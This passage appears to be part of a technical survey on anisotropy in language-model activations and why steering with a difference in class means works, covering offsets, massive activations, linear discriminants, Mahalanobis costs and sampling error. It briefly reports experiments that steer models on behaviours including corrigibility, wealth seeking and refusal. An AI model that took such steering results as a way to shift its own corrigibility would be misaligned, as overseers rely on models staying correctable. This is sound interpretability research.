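| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 118 / 356 / 914 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 96 / 517 / 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 9 / 50 / 452 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 8 / 130 / 794 | 11 / 70 / 611 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 310 / 896 / 2,279 | 41 / 299 / 1,550 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 240 / 727 / 2,051 | 35 / 187 / 1,119 |

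At the middle layer, a single direction accounts for at least 90% of the variance in three of these models, while in Llama 3.1 8B it takes half of all directions to reach 90%. The newest models in the table date from 2024, so these results may not hold for the open-weight models of 2026.

The split between the two groups may come largely from the first token rather than from a difference in architecture. Li and Subramani note that the collapse coincides with very large values, up to about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, against 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. Yet Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first token's vector is enormous in LLaMA3 8B too. Both results can hold if Li and Subramani's sample includes the first token for one group of models but not for the other. The standard tokenizers of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 place a special start token before the text, and this token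 is never one of the sampled words. The tokenizers of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 add no start token, so a word that opens a sentence is in the first position. If one sampled word in a hundred were in that position, with a vector 100 times as long as the rest, it would account for about 99% of the variance. Li and Subramani did not test this explanation, and repeating their count without the first position would settle it.

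Anyone doing so should leave out the first position, whatever token occupies it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) compared models trained with and without a start token fixed in the first position. In models trained with it, deleting the token at run time removed the attention sink and made predictions much worse. Models trained without it formed a slightly weaker sink at whichever token came first.

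Even the models that avoid the collapse are far from isotropic. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the top 240 directions hold half of the variance, while the bottom 2,045 hold a tenth. The average variance in the top group is about 43 times that in the bottom group, so the condition number κ is at least that large. A step of one standard deviation in a typical direction of the top group would be about 6.5 standard deviations in a typical direction of the bottom group. For the last layer, the same calculation gives a variance ratio of at least 425.

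These figures pool activations from all kinds of words. Steering requires Σ, the covariance within one class, which is usually measured at one fixed position, such as the answer letter in contrastive activation addition. Activations at the answer letter never include the first token's, so the one-dimensional spectra are a poor guide to their spread. The Llama and OLMo figures are probably closer, but activations from a single position in similar prompts lack much of the variety of ordinary text, so their spread could be even narrower.

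### The offset in the rest of the prompt

Leaving out the early tokens does not remove the shared offset. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, measured it in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and 2,560 dimensions, ignoring the first 16 positions of every document. Between layers 2 and 28, the average length of an activation grew from 26 to 132. The length of the mean vector grew from 9 to 51, staying between 33% and 44% of the average activation length. If lengths do not vary much, this implies a mean cosine of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, which is clearly above zero but far below the near-perfect similarity reported for GPT-2's last layer.

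The offset is stable only within one kind of text. After layer normalisation, the mean computed on one set of prose had a cosine of 0.97 to 0.98 with the mean on other prose, 0.76 to 0.84 with the mean on code, and almost zero with the mean on a single repeated token. An offset estimated on prose is therefore only approximately right when the model is writing code. Token types, such as digits and the beginnings of words, also have their own means, but the differences between these means account for only 2% to 4% of the variance around the overall mean.

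### Rare tokens and sharp attention as causes

The oldest explanation for anisotropy is that it comes from rare tokens. During training, the loss raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of all the others. Tokens that are almost never correct therefore have their vectors pushed in much the same direction at every step, so the vectors drift together. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, trace this account to Gao and colleagues and to a 2021 paper by Biś and colleagues. Biś and colleagues found that subtracting the mean vector left the representations almost perfectly isotropic.

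Godey and colleagues tested whether rare tokens are the whole cause of high mean cosines by examining language models that read and predict single characters or bytes. These models have tiny vocabularies and no rare words to learn, so their mean cosines should be low if the explanation is right. Their mean cosines were high in at least one layer, and often higher than those of models that predict words or word pieces. Three families of speech models also had mean cosines of at least 0.2 in every layer.

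In Phi-2, nearly every attention and feed-forward block adds a small constant vector in roughly the same direction, and these vectors sum to an offset that grows with depth. The offset does not come from the input embeddings. Tuomi found that the mean embedding has a length of just 0.42 and is almost perpendicular to the mean activation in deep layers. Rare tokens may still distort the vocabulary vectors, but they cannot explain anisotropy on their own.

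Godey and colleagues propose sharp attention instead. An attention head is sharp when most of its weight goes to a few tokens. This requires large dot products between queries and keys, which can arise if the mean query and mean key move away from the origin along a common axis. When they added the same vector to every input of an untrained transformer block, attention grew sharper as the vector got longer. As they trained a BERT model, its mean query and mean key moved towards the same direction in the early layers and towards opposite directions in the late ones, while attention became sharper in every layer.

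This is good evidence that offsets and sharp attention occur together, but it does not establish which causes the other, and Godey and colleagues mention both possibilities. The effect in the untrained block was also slight when the added vector was short. Tuomi trained a 160-million-parameter model whose attention blocks could not write to the residual stream, and the constant component that holds back its feed-forward units still formed. This was a single training run of a small model, but it suggests that an offset of this kind does not require attention.

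In a copy of Phi-2 with random weights, the mean accounted for 54% of the average activation length at layer 2 and 78% at layer 28, more than in the trained model. This is a further difficulty for any explanation based on training, because it shows that the architecture alone can produce a large offset. In Phi-2, training seems to have reduced the offset and kept it at a steady share of the activation length.

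### Syntax and learning dynamics

Bernas and colleagues argue that the cause is partly linguistic, because syntax favours a low-dimensional arrangement of tokens, and that gradient descent then amplifies the directions this arrangement already uses. This amplification follows from the gradient for a linear layer's weights, which is a sum of products of error signals and the activations that entered the layer. Directions in which activations are large and variable therefore receive larger updates, the layer comes to depend on them more, and later updates reinforce them again.

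Bernas and colleagues tested this on ten models, including Pythia, SmolLM2 and EuroBERT. They fitted a small set of main directions to activations from early in training, then compared the gradient energy along these directions with the energy along an equal number of other directions. Early in training, the main directions often had at least ten times as much energy per direction. This ratio usually fell later in training, for example from 20.6 to 1.6 in the last layer of EuroBERT-610m. They conclude that anisotropy sets in early and then persists.

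The test supports a weaker claim than this, because the gradient contains the activation as a factor and so would tend to be larger along high-variance directions even if the errors were random. A high ratio confirms that the feedback loop can occur in the model, but doesn't show how much of the final anisotropy the loop produced. The argument about syntax has even less support, because none of these experiments varied the syntax of the training text.

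In Pythia and SmolLM2, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less between training checkpoints than those of rare tokens, with a correlation of about −0.5. In the two EuroBERT models, which were trained to predict masked words in text balanced across languages, the correlations were −0.2 and 0.1. The models with the weaker frequency effect also had the weaker gradient effect, as the theory predicts, but they differ from the other models in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the cause.

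### Whether the model needs its extreme values

Another explanation is that models develop offsets and massive activations because they use them. Tuomi has direct evidence of this for the offset. Each hidden unit in a feed-forward block computes a weighted sum of its input and stays nearly silent if the sum is negative. In the middle layers of Phi-2, the shared mean lowers this sum for more than 99.9% of units, about 50 times as strongly as the bias parameters meant for that purpose. When Tuomi removed the activations' component along the mean direction at layer 10, about nine times as many units fired strongly, and the next-token predictions changed about 24 times as much as when he subtracted equally long components along a random direction. Adding a component of the same size in a random direction did not repair the damage. He found the same coupling between units and mean in every family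 he examined except OPT, where another parameter cancels it. Removing the component also let more units fire in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The evidence on massive activations is more mixed. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested the idea that they are a side effect of using one residual stream for both working memory and the final answer. The study split the residual stream into a scratch stream, which layers can erase, and a protected stream, which layers can only add to and from which the model reads its output. If the idea were right, the protected stream should contain no massive activations. In models with 160 million and 290 million parameters, the protected stream developed an outlier in a fixed coordinate, concentrated on the first token. In the larger model, the outlier's magnitude at the first token was 3.4 times its average over all tokens. Penalising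 the model for writing to the protected stream raised this ratio to 4.7.

Vemula takes this as evidence that the outliers have a function. But the same experiment included a model with normalised queries and keys, a common modification, which predicted text about as well as the others. In that model, the largest coordinate was 6.8 times the median, compared with 28.3 times in the standard model, and it was smaller at the first token than elsewhere. The outlier in the standard 290-million-parameter model was also no larger at the first token than on average, so the baseline lacked the pattern that the experiment was meant to remove.

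Sun and colleagues' results suggest how to reconcile the two positions. When they trained models with extra key and value vectors as explicit constants for attention, massive activations did not develop. The zeroing experiment showed that a trained standard model depends on its massive activations, but it depends on them for the constants they supply, and a different design can supply those constants in another way. GPT OSS has only half of such a replacement. Its heads can divert attention to nothing, but the diverted attention carries no constant value, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that massive activations persist there for this reason.

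### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

The title of Godey and colleagues' paper presents anisotropy as inherent to transformers, but their data include exceptions. Among the vision transformers they measured, MiT was isotropic by mean cosine similarity, and ViT had low values in all layers. Most networks built on convolutions instead of attention were isotropic, which suggests that transformers are more prone to anisotropy.

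Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, reported that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces and linked this to the final layer normalisation. One such family is enough to refute the claim that all transformers have anisotropic embedding spaces, but it does not show that the whole model is isotropic. In Li and Subramani's sample, half the variance in Pythia-6.9B lay in 96 of 4,096 directions at the last layer and in a single direction at the middle layer, though the first token may be responsible for the middle-layer result.

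Much of the disagreement comes from treating anisotropy as one property. A large mean cosine is avoidable, since some trained transformers don't have one. Massive activations are also avoidable, at least in small models. Unequal variance is the most likely of the three to be universal. Every model in Li and Subramani's table has it at every layer they report, including models with no extreme values in the sample. But a pattern across 16 models doesn't prove that the architecture makes unequal variance unavoidable.

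### Is anisotropy a defect?

Researchers first treated anisotropy as a fault because it distorts cosine similarity. In later layers of BERT and GPT-2, cosines no longer matched human judgements of word similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel traced this mismatch to the measurement and found that the layers still held the information about word meaning. Without changing the model, they standardised each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The cosines then agreed better with human judgements, and the apparent decline in later layers went away.

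Forcing a model to be isotropic may make it worse. One reason comes from the result on clusters in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* by Mickus and colleagues, since a model that separates a few categories sharply must have extra variance along the directions between them. Rudman and Eickhoff (2024) tested the effect of isotropy directly by adding a term to the training objective that raises or lowers it. According to Bernas and colleagues, Rudman and Eickhoff found that keeping or increasing anisotropy improved performance in many settings. This finding is hard to reconcile with the view that uneven variance is a defect to be fixed, though it doesn't show that anisotropy is desirable everywhere.

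## Where steering with a difference in means assumes isotropy

Even if uneven variance is normal in a language model, and perhaps useful to it, it could still make δ the wrong vector to add. An argument to this effect runs as follows:

1. If both classes of activations are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, the best readout direction is w = Σ⁻¹δ.
2. This direction is the same as δ only if Σ is isotropic or δ lies along an eigenvector of Σ.
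3. Steering along δ therefore assumes isotropy.

The claims about the readout direction are correct, but they do not imply the conclusion about steering, because the best direction for detecting a trait may not be the best direction for moving an activation.

### The best readout direction

Suppose activations with the trait have mean μ₊, activations without it have mean μ₋, and both classes are normal with covariance Σ. To guess which class an activation h came from, one compares the two probability densities at h. The logarithm of their ratio is

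log p₊(h)/p₋(h) = −½(h − μ₊)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₊) + ½(h − μ₋)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₋)

The terms that are quadratic in h cancel, because both classes have the same Σ. What remains is

log p₊(h)/p₋(h) = δᵀΣ⁻¹h + constant

The comparison therefore depends on h only through its projection onto w = Σ⁻¹δ, and a classifier that compares this projection with the right threshold makes the fewest possible errors. *Covariance-Aware Scoring* (Tamang, Forouzandeh and colleagues, 2026) builds on this classical result to improve a system that matches images with text labels.

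The result does not depend entirely on normal distributions. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1936, looks for the direction that keeps the class means far apart relative to the spread within each class. It maximises

(wᵀδ)² / (wᵀΣw)

and w = Σ⁻¹δ does this for classes of any shape. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies steering to a neural network for particle physics, sets this criterion beside the one that δ maximises:

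(wᵀδ)² / (wᵀw)

The only difference is that the identity matrix replaces Σ. *Detecting* a trait by projecting onto δ therefore ignores the covariance of the activations, which can make detection less accurate. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) uses LDA to detect harmful prompts because prompts with the same label vary so much in length, wording and style. This variation adds noise to a projection onto δ, and LDA reduces the noise by giving less weight to the directions that carry most of it.

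### The angle between δ and the readout direction

The vectors Σ⁻¹δ and δ point the same way exactly when δ is an eigenvector of Σ. In an isotropic cloud every direction is an eigenvector, so the two agree for every trait. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states this for classes with equal, spherical covariances. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) add that the two directions stay close if the covariance's condition number κ is small enough. They first add a small multiple of the identity to the covariance.

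Tamang and colleagues give the exact limit. If θ is the angle between δ and Σ⁻¹δ, then

cos θ ≥ 2√κ / (1 + κ)

This is a form of the Kantorovich inequality, a 1948 result about matrices. The angle can be at most 37 degrees when κ = 4 and at most 79 degrees when κ = 100. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, κ was at least 43 for ordinary text, so the upper limit on the angle is at least 73 degrees.

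A two-dimensional example reaches the limit:

Σ = diag(100, 1), δ = (10, 1), w = Σ⁻¹δ = (0.1, 1)

The standard deviations are 10 on the long axis and 1 on the short axis, and the class means differ by one standard deviation on each. Both axes are therefore equally informative about the class, but the long axis accounts for nearly all the length of δ, the difference in means. The angle between δ and the linear discriminant direction w is 78.6 degrees. The class means are 1.01 standard deviations apart when projected onto δ and 1.41 apart when projected onto w. With equally common classes and a threshold halfway between the means, a classifier would be wrong about 31% of the time along δ and 24% along w.

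This is the worst case for κ = 100, and most choices of δ would give a smaller angle. Clouds B and C from the discussion of isotropy measures both have κ = 100, B because of one long direction and C because of one thin one. If each describes the spread within a class, and δ has equal components along all 100 principal axes, the angle between δ and w is about 6 degrees in cloud B and 79 degrees in cloud C. In cloud B, Σ⁻¹ shrinks one component out of a hundred, which hardly changes the direction. In cloud C, it multiplies one component by 100, and that component dominates the result. A single rogue dimension with a very large variance therefore produces a large angle between δ and w only if δ has much of its length there.

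The low-variance directions that can turn w far from δ are also hard to estimate. Tamang and colleagues simulated 20 normally distributed classes in 64 dimensions, with 40 training samples per class. Correcting for the covariance did not improve accuracy at κ = 1. As κ rose, the improvement grew, levelled off, and then shrank at very large κ. They attribute the decline to unreliable estimates in the low-variance directions.

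### Reading a trait and moving an activation

The step from reading to steering finds some apparent support in Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*. They interpret several steering methods as moving an activation uphill on the log density ratio, towards places where the desired class is relatively more common. For contrastive activation addition (CAA), they model the classes as two normal distributions with identity covariance. The gradient of the log ratio is then

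−(h − μ₊) + (h − μ₋) = μ₊ − μ₋ = δ

at every point h, so CAA amounts to one step in the direction of steepest ascent. If the covariance were Σ instead, the gradient would be Σ⁻¹δ. It is tempting to conclude that CAA is correct only when Σ = I.

But Dalili and colleagues' interpretation of CAA need not be the only one that justifies the method. The gradient, Σ⁻¹δ, is the steepest direction only among steps of equal raw length. Among steps of equal Mahalanobis length, the steepest direction is Σ times the gradient, which is ΣΣ⁻¹δ = δ whatever the shape of the covariance.

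The same cancellation appears if one asks for the cheapest way to change what a probe detects. Let s be the vector to add, and suppose it has to raise the readout wᵀh by a fixed amount c while moving as few standard deviations as possible:

minimise sᵀΣ⁻¹s, subject to wᵀs = c

At the minimum, Σ⁻¹s is proportional to w, so s is proportional to Σw. Since w = Σ⁻¹δ, this gives

s ∝ ΣΣ⁻¹δ = δ

If the cost were raw length instead, the best s would be proportional to w. In the two-dimensional example, the pushes that raise the readout by 1 are:

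| Direction of the push | Vector added | Raw length | Squared Mahalanobis cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along δ | (5, 0.5) | 5.02 | 0.50 |
| Along w | (0.099, 0.990) | 0.995 | 0.98 |

The push along δ is five times as long, but it moves the activation by only half a standard deviation on each axis. The push along w moves it by almost a full standard deviation on the short axis and hardly at all on the long one. So δ is better for keeping activations within their usual range, although w gives a shorter added vector. A short vector is useful if the later layers respond equally to a unit step in every direction, but the argument about readouts doesn't establish that they do.

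Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, arrive at δ without using a readout at all. They start from pairs of activations, h₊ with the trait and h₋ without it, and ask which fixed vector v brings each h₋ as close as possible to its partner on average. The quantity to minimise is

E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

The function is convex and its derivative with respect to v is zero at v = E[h₊ − h₋] = δ, so it is minimized at v = δ, whatever the covariance.

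One might object that the squared raw length in this formula treats all directions alike, so that isotropy has come in through the choice of error. But any other quadratic measure gives the same answer. Write e = h₊ − h₋ and let M be any positive definite matrix, meaning one that assigns a positive cost to every nonzero error. Then

E[(e − v)ᵀM(e − v)] = E[(e − δ)ᵀM(e − δ)] + (δ − v)ᵀM(δ − v)

The first term on the right does not depend on v, and the second is zero when v = δ and positive otherwise. The best vector is therefore δ whether M is the identity, Σ⁻¹ or the output-sensitivity matrix G (if G is positive definite).

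If both classes are normal with a shared covariance Σ, as the argument against δ assumes, then adding δ to every trait-free activation exactly reproduces the distribution of the other class, however elongated that distribution is. Adding a multiple of w does this only if w is parallel to δ.

Im and Li's theorem has a limitation, however, which is that it lets v be as long as it likes. Suppose an engineer caps the raw length of v but still wants to leave the smallest possible Mahalanobis distance between the class means. The best vector is then

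v = (I + λΣ)⁻¹δ

where λ is zero if the cap is loose and grows as the cap tightens. Under a very tight cap, v points almost exactly along Σ⁻¹δ, so the readout direction becomes the right one after all. This happens because the engineer is measuring the goal in standard deviations and the cap in raw length. If both used the same measure, the best vector would simply be a shortened δ.

The theorem also covers matching activations only on average. Im and Li point out that it guarantees nothing for an individual prompt, and a smaller gap between activations may not produce the intended change in behaviour.

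### When δ is also the shortest path

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, prove that δ can be the shortest route in raw length too, even in an anisotropic cloud. They make two assumptions about the activations:

- The activations of both classes together form an elliptical cloud, in which the density depends only on the Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean.
- A flat boundary perpendicular to one of the cloud's principal axes, u, separates the classes perfectly.

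Under these assumptions, each activation has an equally likely mirror image across the axis u that belongs to the same class. Averaging over a class therefore cancels the components perpendicular to u. Both class means lie on the axis, so δ points along it. Since u is perpendicular to the boundary, moving along u reaches the boundary in the shortest raw distance.

The matrix Σ in this proof is the covariance of the whole cloud, whereas the readout formula uses the covariance within a class. This difference does not affect the result. Removing the variance due to the gap between the class means changes only the variance along u, so u is still an eigenvector of the average within-class covariance. The eigenvector condition therefore holds, and δ and w point in the same direction.

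Bodin and colleagues call their principal-axis assumption mild, in the sense that u can be an axis with little variance. But the assumption is quite restrictive if the variances along the principal axes are all different, because a cloud in 4,096 dimensions then has only 4,096 such axes, and the boundary for the trait has to be perpendicular to one of them. It isn't obvious why trait boundaries in a model would line up this way.

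If the boundary is perpendicular to some other direction n, an elliptical cloud gives δ ∝ Σn instead. The shortest path across the boundary is then along n in Euclidean distance, but still along δ in Mahalanobis distance. This is the same difference as between w and δ earlier, except that the classes are now two parts of one cloud rather than two normal distributions.

One can test the eigenvector condition on a real model by computing Σδ and checking whether it is parallel to δ. This avoids inverting the covariance matrix, which would magnify errors in the low-variance directions.

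### Comparing the vectors in experiments

Im and Li compared four ways of building a steering vector from the same pairs of activations, all at layer 13 of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The candidates were the mean difference, the weights of a trained classifier, the top principal component of all the activations, and the top principal component of the pairwise differences. They tested seven behaviours, including corrigibility and wealth seeking. For the multiple-choice questions, they chose the strength of each vector on separate validation data. For the open-ended questions, they added and subtracted each vector at strength 1, and GPT-4 rated the answers out of 10. Averaged over the seven behaviours, the results were:

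| Vector | Probability of target answer, vector added | Probability of target answer, vector subtracted | Open-ended rating, added minus subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 71% | 23% | 1.1 |
| Classifier weights | 56% | 33% | 1.7 |
| Top component of activations | 53% | 45% | 0.2 |
| Top component of differences | 53% | 42% | −0.1 |

The mean difference did best on all seven multiple-choice sets in both directions. On the open-ended questions, it did best on four of the seven, and the classifier did best on the other three. The classifier also had the larger average effect on the open-ended questions, mostly because it changed the corrigibility score by 7.6 points, compared with 2.3 for the mean difference. The vectors had different lengths, so a fixed strength of 1 did not shift the activations equally. Im and Li found that the classifier's vector was much shorter than the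 mean difference in the corrigibility data.

On questions where the model already preferred the target answer, adding the mean difference lowered that answer's probability for every behaviour, by 7 to 53 percentage points, while adding the classifier's vector raised it every time, by 1 to 12 points. Im and Li's theorem explains why this can happen: the objective measures only how well v moves trait-free activations. Steering adds the same vector to an activation that already has the trait, which may end up well past the class it started in.

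The comparison with the classifier is weaker evidence about isotropy than it seems, because the classifier's weights are not exactly Σ⁻¹δ. Im and Li show that the first training step of a logistic classifier with no intercept and zero initial weights gives weights exactly parallel to δ. With unlimited data from normally distributed classes that share the covariance Σ, a logistic classifier with an intercept would converge to Σ⁻¹δ. In practice, the trained weights differ from Σ⁻¹δ and depend on the number of training steps and the sample.

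### Why principal components can miss the trait

The poor results for principal components have a clearer connection with isotropy. For two classes of equal size, the top component of all the activations is the direction u of length 1 that maximises

uᵀΣu + ¼(uᵀδ)²

If Σ is isotropic, the first term is the same for every u, so the top component lies along δ. If Σ is not isotropic, the top component can lie along a long axis of the cloud, even when that axis is unrelated to the trait. Suppose Σ = diag(100, 1) and δ = (0, 4), so the class means are four standard deviations apart on the short axis. The pooled variance is 100 on the long axis and 5 on the short one, so the top component is perpendicular to δ even though the classes barely overlap.

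Using pairwise differences removes whatever the two members of a pair share. But principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean first, and the mean of the differences is δ itself, so the top component is the direction in which the differences vary most from one pair to the next. Im and Li give the extreme case, in which every pair differs by the same vector. The mean difference recovers that vector perfectly, while the top component is undefined because the differences have no variance. In their corrigibility data, the two classes differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the top component of the differences.

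Steering with the top principal component of the activations therefore depends on isotropy in a way that steering with δ does not. The top component points along δ only if the variance within each class is the same in every direction, or if δ is itself a principal axis and the gap between the classes makes it the axis with the most variance.

### Direct tests of Σ⁻¹δ

Some researchers have acted on the argument against δ. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026), for example, derives Σ⁻¹δ from the ratio that LDA maximises and uses it as the steering vector in its DynaSteer method. But δ has done better than Σ⁻¹δ in the direct comparisons so far.

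The largest of them comes from *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how well steering makes a model answer in a chosen language. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages, and its score combines the share of answers in the target language with their relevance. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the mean difference scored 84.5 on average, a logistic probe 48.6, and Σ⁻¹δ 23.6. The mean difference beat Σ⁻¹δ in all 32 languages. A method based on principal components scored 15.1, but it used a 20-dimensional subspace, so it differs from both of Im and Li's.

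The test was not perfectly even, because the mean difference used 10 million tokens per language and Σ⁻¹δ used 100,000. The mean difference also compared the target language with the source language, while Σ⁻¹δ compared it with all the other languages together. Still, 100,000 tokens is about 24 for each of the model's 4,096 dimensions, so noise in the covariance probably does not explain the 61-point gap by itself, though tokens from the same document are not independent samples.

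Noise is a much better explanation for the result of Pham and colleagues, who compared the mean difference δ with Σ⁻¹δ in a refusal test on two models. The mean difference was stronger overall, and they suspect they had too few samples to estimate the covariance. Their general set-up for this task uses 256 example prompts. Two classes with 256 examples between them give a within-class covariance matrix of rank at most 254, while the models have thousands of dimensions. In every remaining direction, the inverse depends only on the small constant they added to make inversion possible. The experiment therefore shows that Σ⁻¹δ is a poor choice with a small sample, but not how it would perform with the true covariance.

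*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies how models handle conflicting instructions, found a similar gap between reading and steering. At layer 12, a mean difference corrected for the covariance separated the classes better than any other direction in the study, but adding it to the activations reached a success score of only 0.156 and led to refusals and repetitive text. This is evidence that the best readout can be a bad steering vector. Some readout directions do steer well, since an average of four logistic probes gave much better control. The comparison did not include δ without the correction, so it provides no evidence that δ is a good steering vector.

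None of these experiments varied only the covariance, so they cannot establish that anisotropy caused the differences. But they do contradict the advice to replace δ with Σ⁻¹δ, which the argument against δ seems to support.

### Where isotropy does enter

Steering with δ can still depend on isotropy in four places.

One place where steering with a difference in means assumes isotropy is the estimate of δ, the difference between the class means. The derivations treat the class means as known, but in practice they are estimated from a limited set of prompts. Sampling error is largest along the directions in which activations vary most, and accidental differences between the two sets of prompts often have their largest effect along those directions too.

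The choice of step size can also assume isotropy. Engineers often scale steering vectors to length 1 and then multiply them by a common strength α. The *CLaS-Bench* and Pham experiments also scaled their vectors to length 1, then tuned or fixed α. In the two-dimensional example, a step of length 10 covers 1.4 standard deviations along δ but 10 along the short axis. A strength that is harmless for one vector can therefore be extreme for another, even if both point in sensible directions.

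Isotropy also matters for the effect on the model's output. If the aim is to change the readout by a fixed amount while disturbing the next-token predictions as little as possible, the cost of a small step s is sᵀGs, and the best step is

s ∝ G⁻¹w = G⁻¹Σ⁻¹δ

This gives Σ⁻¹δ when G is proportional to the identity, so the argument against δ succeeds in that case, but it gives δ when G is proportional to Σ⁻¹. The answer for a real model depends on its G and on whether its later layers read the trait along w. Activation statistics cannot determine that answer.

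Finally, the choice of control can assume isotropy. To check that a steering vector works because of its direction, researchers often compare it with a random vector of the same raw length. In the example, δ has a length of 10.05 and a squared Mahalanobis length of 2. A random vector of that raw length has a squared Mahalanobis length of 51 on average, equivalent to a step of about 7 standard deviations instead of 1.4. If the random vector ruins the text and δ does not, the reason may be that the random vector pushed the activations much further from their normal range. A fairer control would match the Mahalanobis length as well, for instance by drawing the random vector from a normal distribution with covariance Σ and rescaling it.

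## How the offset and non-target variance enter a steering vector

The case for adding δ depends on δ being the shift due to the trait alone. In practice, an engineer estimates δ by averaging activations over two sets of prompts and subtracting one mean from the other, and the result can contain more than that shift. The offset remains if the engineer uses one mean without subtracting the other, and part of it remains after subtraction if the two sets have different offsets. Chance differences between the examples also remain if the sets are too small, but systematic differences, such as one set being mostly about sport, remain however large the sets are.

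### The shared offset

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each activation from a set of texts with some trait as

hᵢ = aᵢf + b + eᵢ

Here f is the direction for the trait, aᵢ is how strongly text i shows it, b is the offset common to all the model's activations, and eᵢ is whatever else is particular to the text. If the eᵢ average out to zero, the mean over many texts is

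mean(h) ≈ af + b

where a is the average of the aᵢ. The offset survives because it is the same in every term. Someone who steers with this plain mean adds more offset along with the trait, and the offset can easily be the larger part. At layer 28 of Phi-2, where the offset has a length of 51, a perpendicular trait component of length 5 would give a plain mean about 84 degrees away from f.

Subtracting the mean of a second set removes the problem, provided that both sets have the same b:

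(a₊f + b) − (a₋f + b) = (a₊ − a₋)f

A difference in means therefore needs no separate correction for a shared offset. For traits with no obvious opposite, such as the style of fantasy stories, Jorgensen and colleagues instead subtract the average activation over a sample of ordinary training text, a method they call mean-centring. The idea comes from Mu and Viswanath's work on word vectors.

A related shortcut, which *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes as common, is to subtract the mean of the whole dataset, including the examples that have the trait. If a share p of the examples have it, the result is

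μ₊ − [pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋] = (1 − p)δ

which points the same way as δ and is only shorter, so a larger α makes up for it.

To test the effect of centring, Jorgensen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 200 short stories in each of three genres and averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over each set. They then used the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the model's output matrix and lists the highest-scoring tokens. At layer 29, the plain means for all three genres had the same top five tokens: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", the science-fiction list began with "humankind" and "humanity", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

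Centring also improved steering. A function vector is meant to make a model carry out a task, such as naming the capital when the prompt contains only the country. The simplest way to build one is to average activations over prompts that contain worked examples of the task. When Jorgensen and colleagues added such vectors at layer 15 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, average accuracy over six tasks was 29.2% without centring and 45.7% with it. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French, while the other four tasks, such as forming plurals, improved only a little. In a separate test on GPT-2 Small, continuations of toxic comments were less toxic with a centred vector from affectionate texts than with an uncentred one.

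Jorgensen and colleagues expected centring to help most where anisotropy was strongest. But they report that it did not improve GPT-J at every layer, and that changes in mean cosine similarity did not predict at which layers it would help.

The mean cosine depends on the size of the offset relative to the spread of the activations, whereas the contamination of a plain mean depends on the size of the offset relative to the trait component. The trait component can be small in a layer with a low mean cosine, so contamination can still be large there. The harm also depends on how later layers respond to the extra offset, which neither the mean cosine nor the contamination measures. The experiments are good evidence for subtracting the offset, but they do not show that more anisotropic layers benefit more.

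The offset cancels only if both sets of texts share it. In Phi-2, the offsets on prose and on code point in somewhat different directions. If they were equally long, their difference would be 57% to 69% as long as either one, based on the cosines Tuomi measured, and a contrast between code and prose would include all of it. Mean-centring has the same limitation. In layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, "swirling", "clenched" and "longing" scored high on the centred sports vector, and "News", "USD" and "Advertisement" scored low on the centred fantasy vector. These words reflect the difference between GPT-3.5's fiction and ordinary web pages at least as much as the genre.

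### Sampling error

Suppose an engineer has n independent examples of each class, and both classes have covariance Σ. The average of n activations misses the true mean by a random error with covariance Σ/n. The errors in the two averages are independent, so their covariances add when one average is subtracted from the other:

covariance of the error in δ = Σ/n + Σ/n = 2Σ/n

The expected squared error along a unit vector u is 2uᵀΣu/n, so it is largest in the directions where activations vary most.

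For example, let ‖δ‖² be 5% of the total variance tr Σ, and let a single direction, perpendicular to δ, hold half of that variance. With n = 20, the expected squared error along that direction is

2 × ½ tr Σ / 20 = 0.05 tr Σ = ‖δ‖²

A direction unrelated to the trait then typically adds about as much length to the steering vector as the trait does. With n = 500, the expected squared error is 0.002 tr Σ, or 1/25 of ‖δ‖².

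The remaining directions together contribute the same amount of error again, so at n = 20 the total is 2‖δ‖². Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough*, prove a bound that converts this total into an angle. They study how to remove a shift between two sources of data, such as two medical devices, but they estimate the shift with the same difference in means. In the notation used here, their bound for uneven noise amounts to

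expected squared cosine between estimate and δ ≥ ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + 2 tr Σ / n)

In the example, this guarantees only 0.33 at n = 20 but 0.93 at n = 500.

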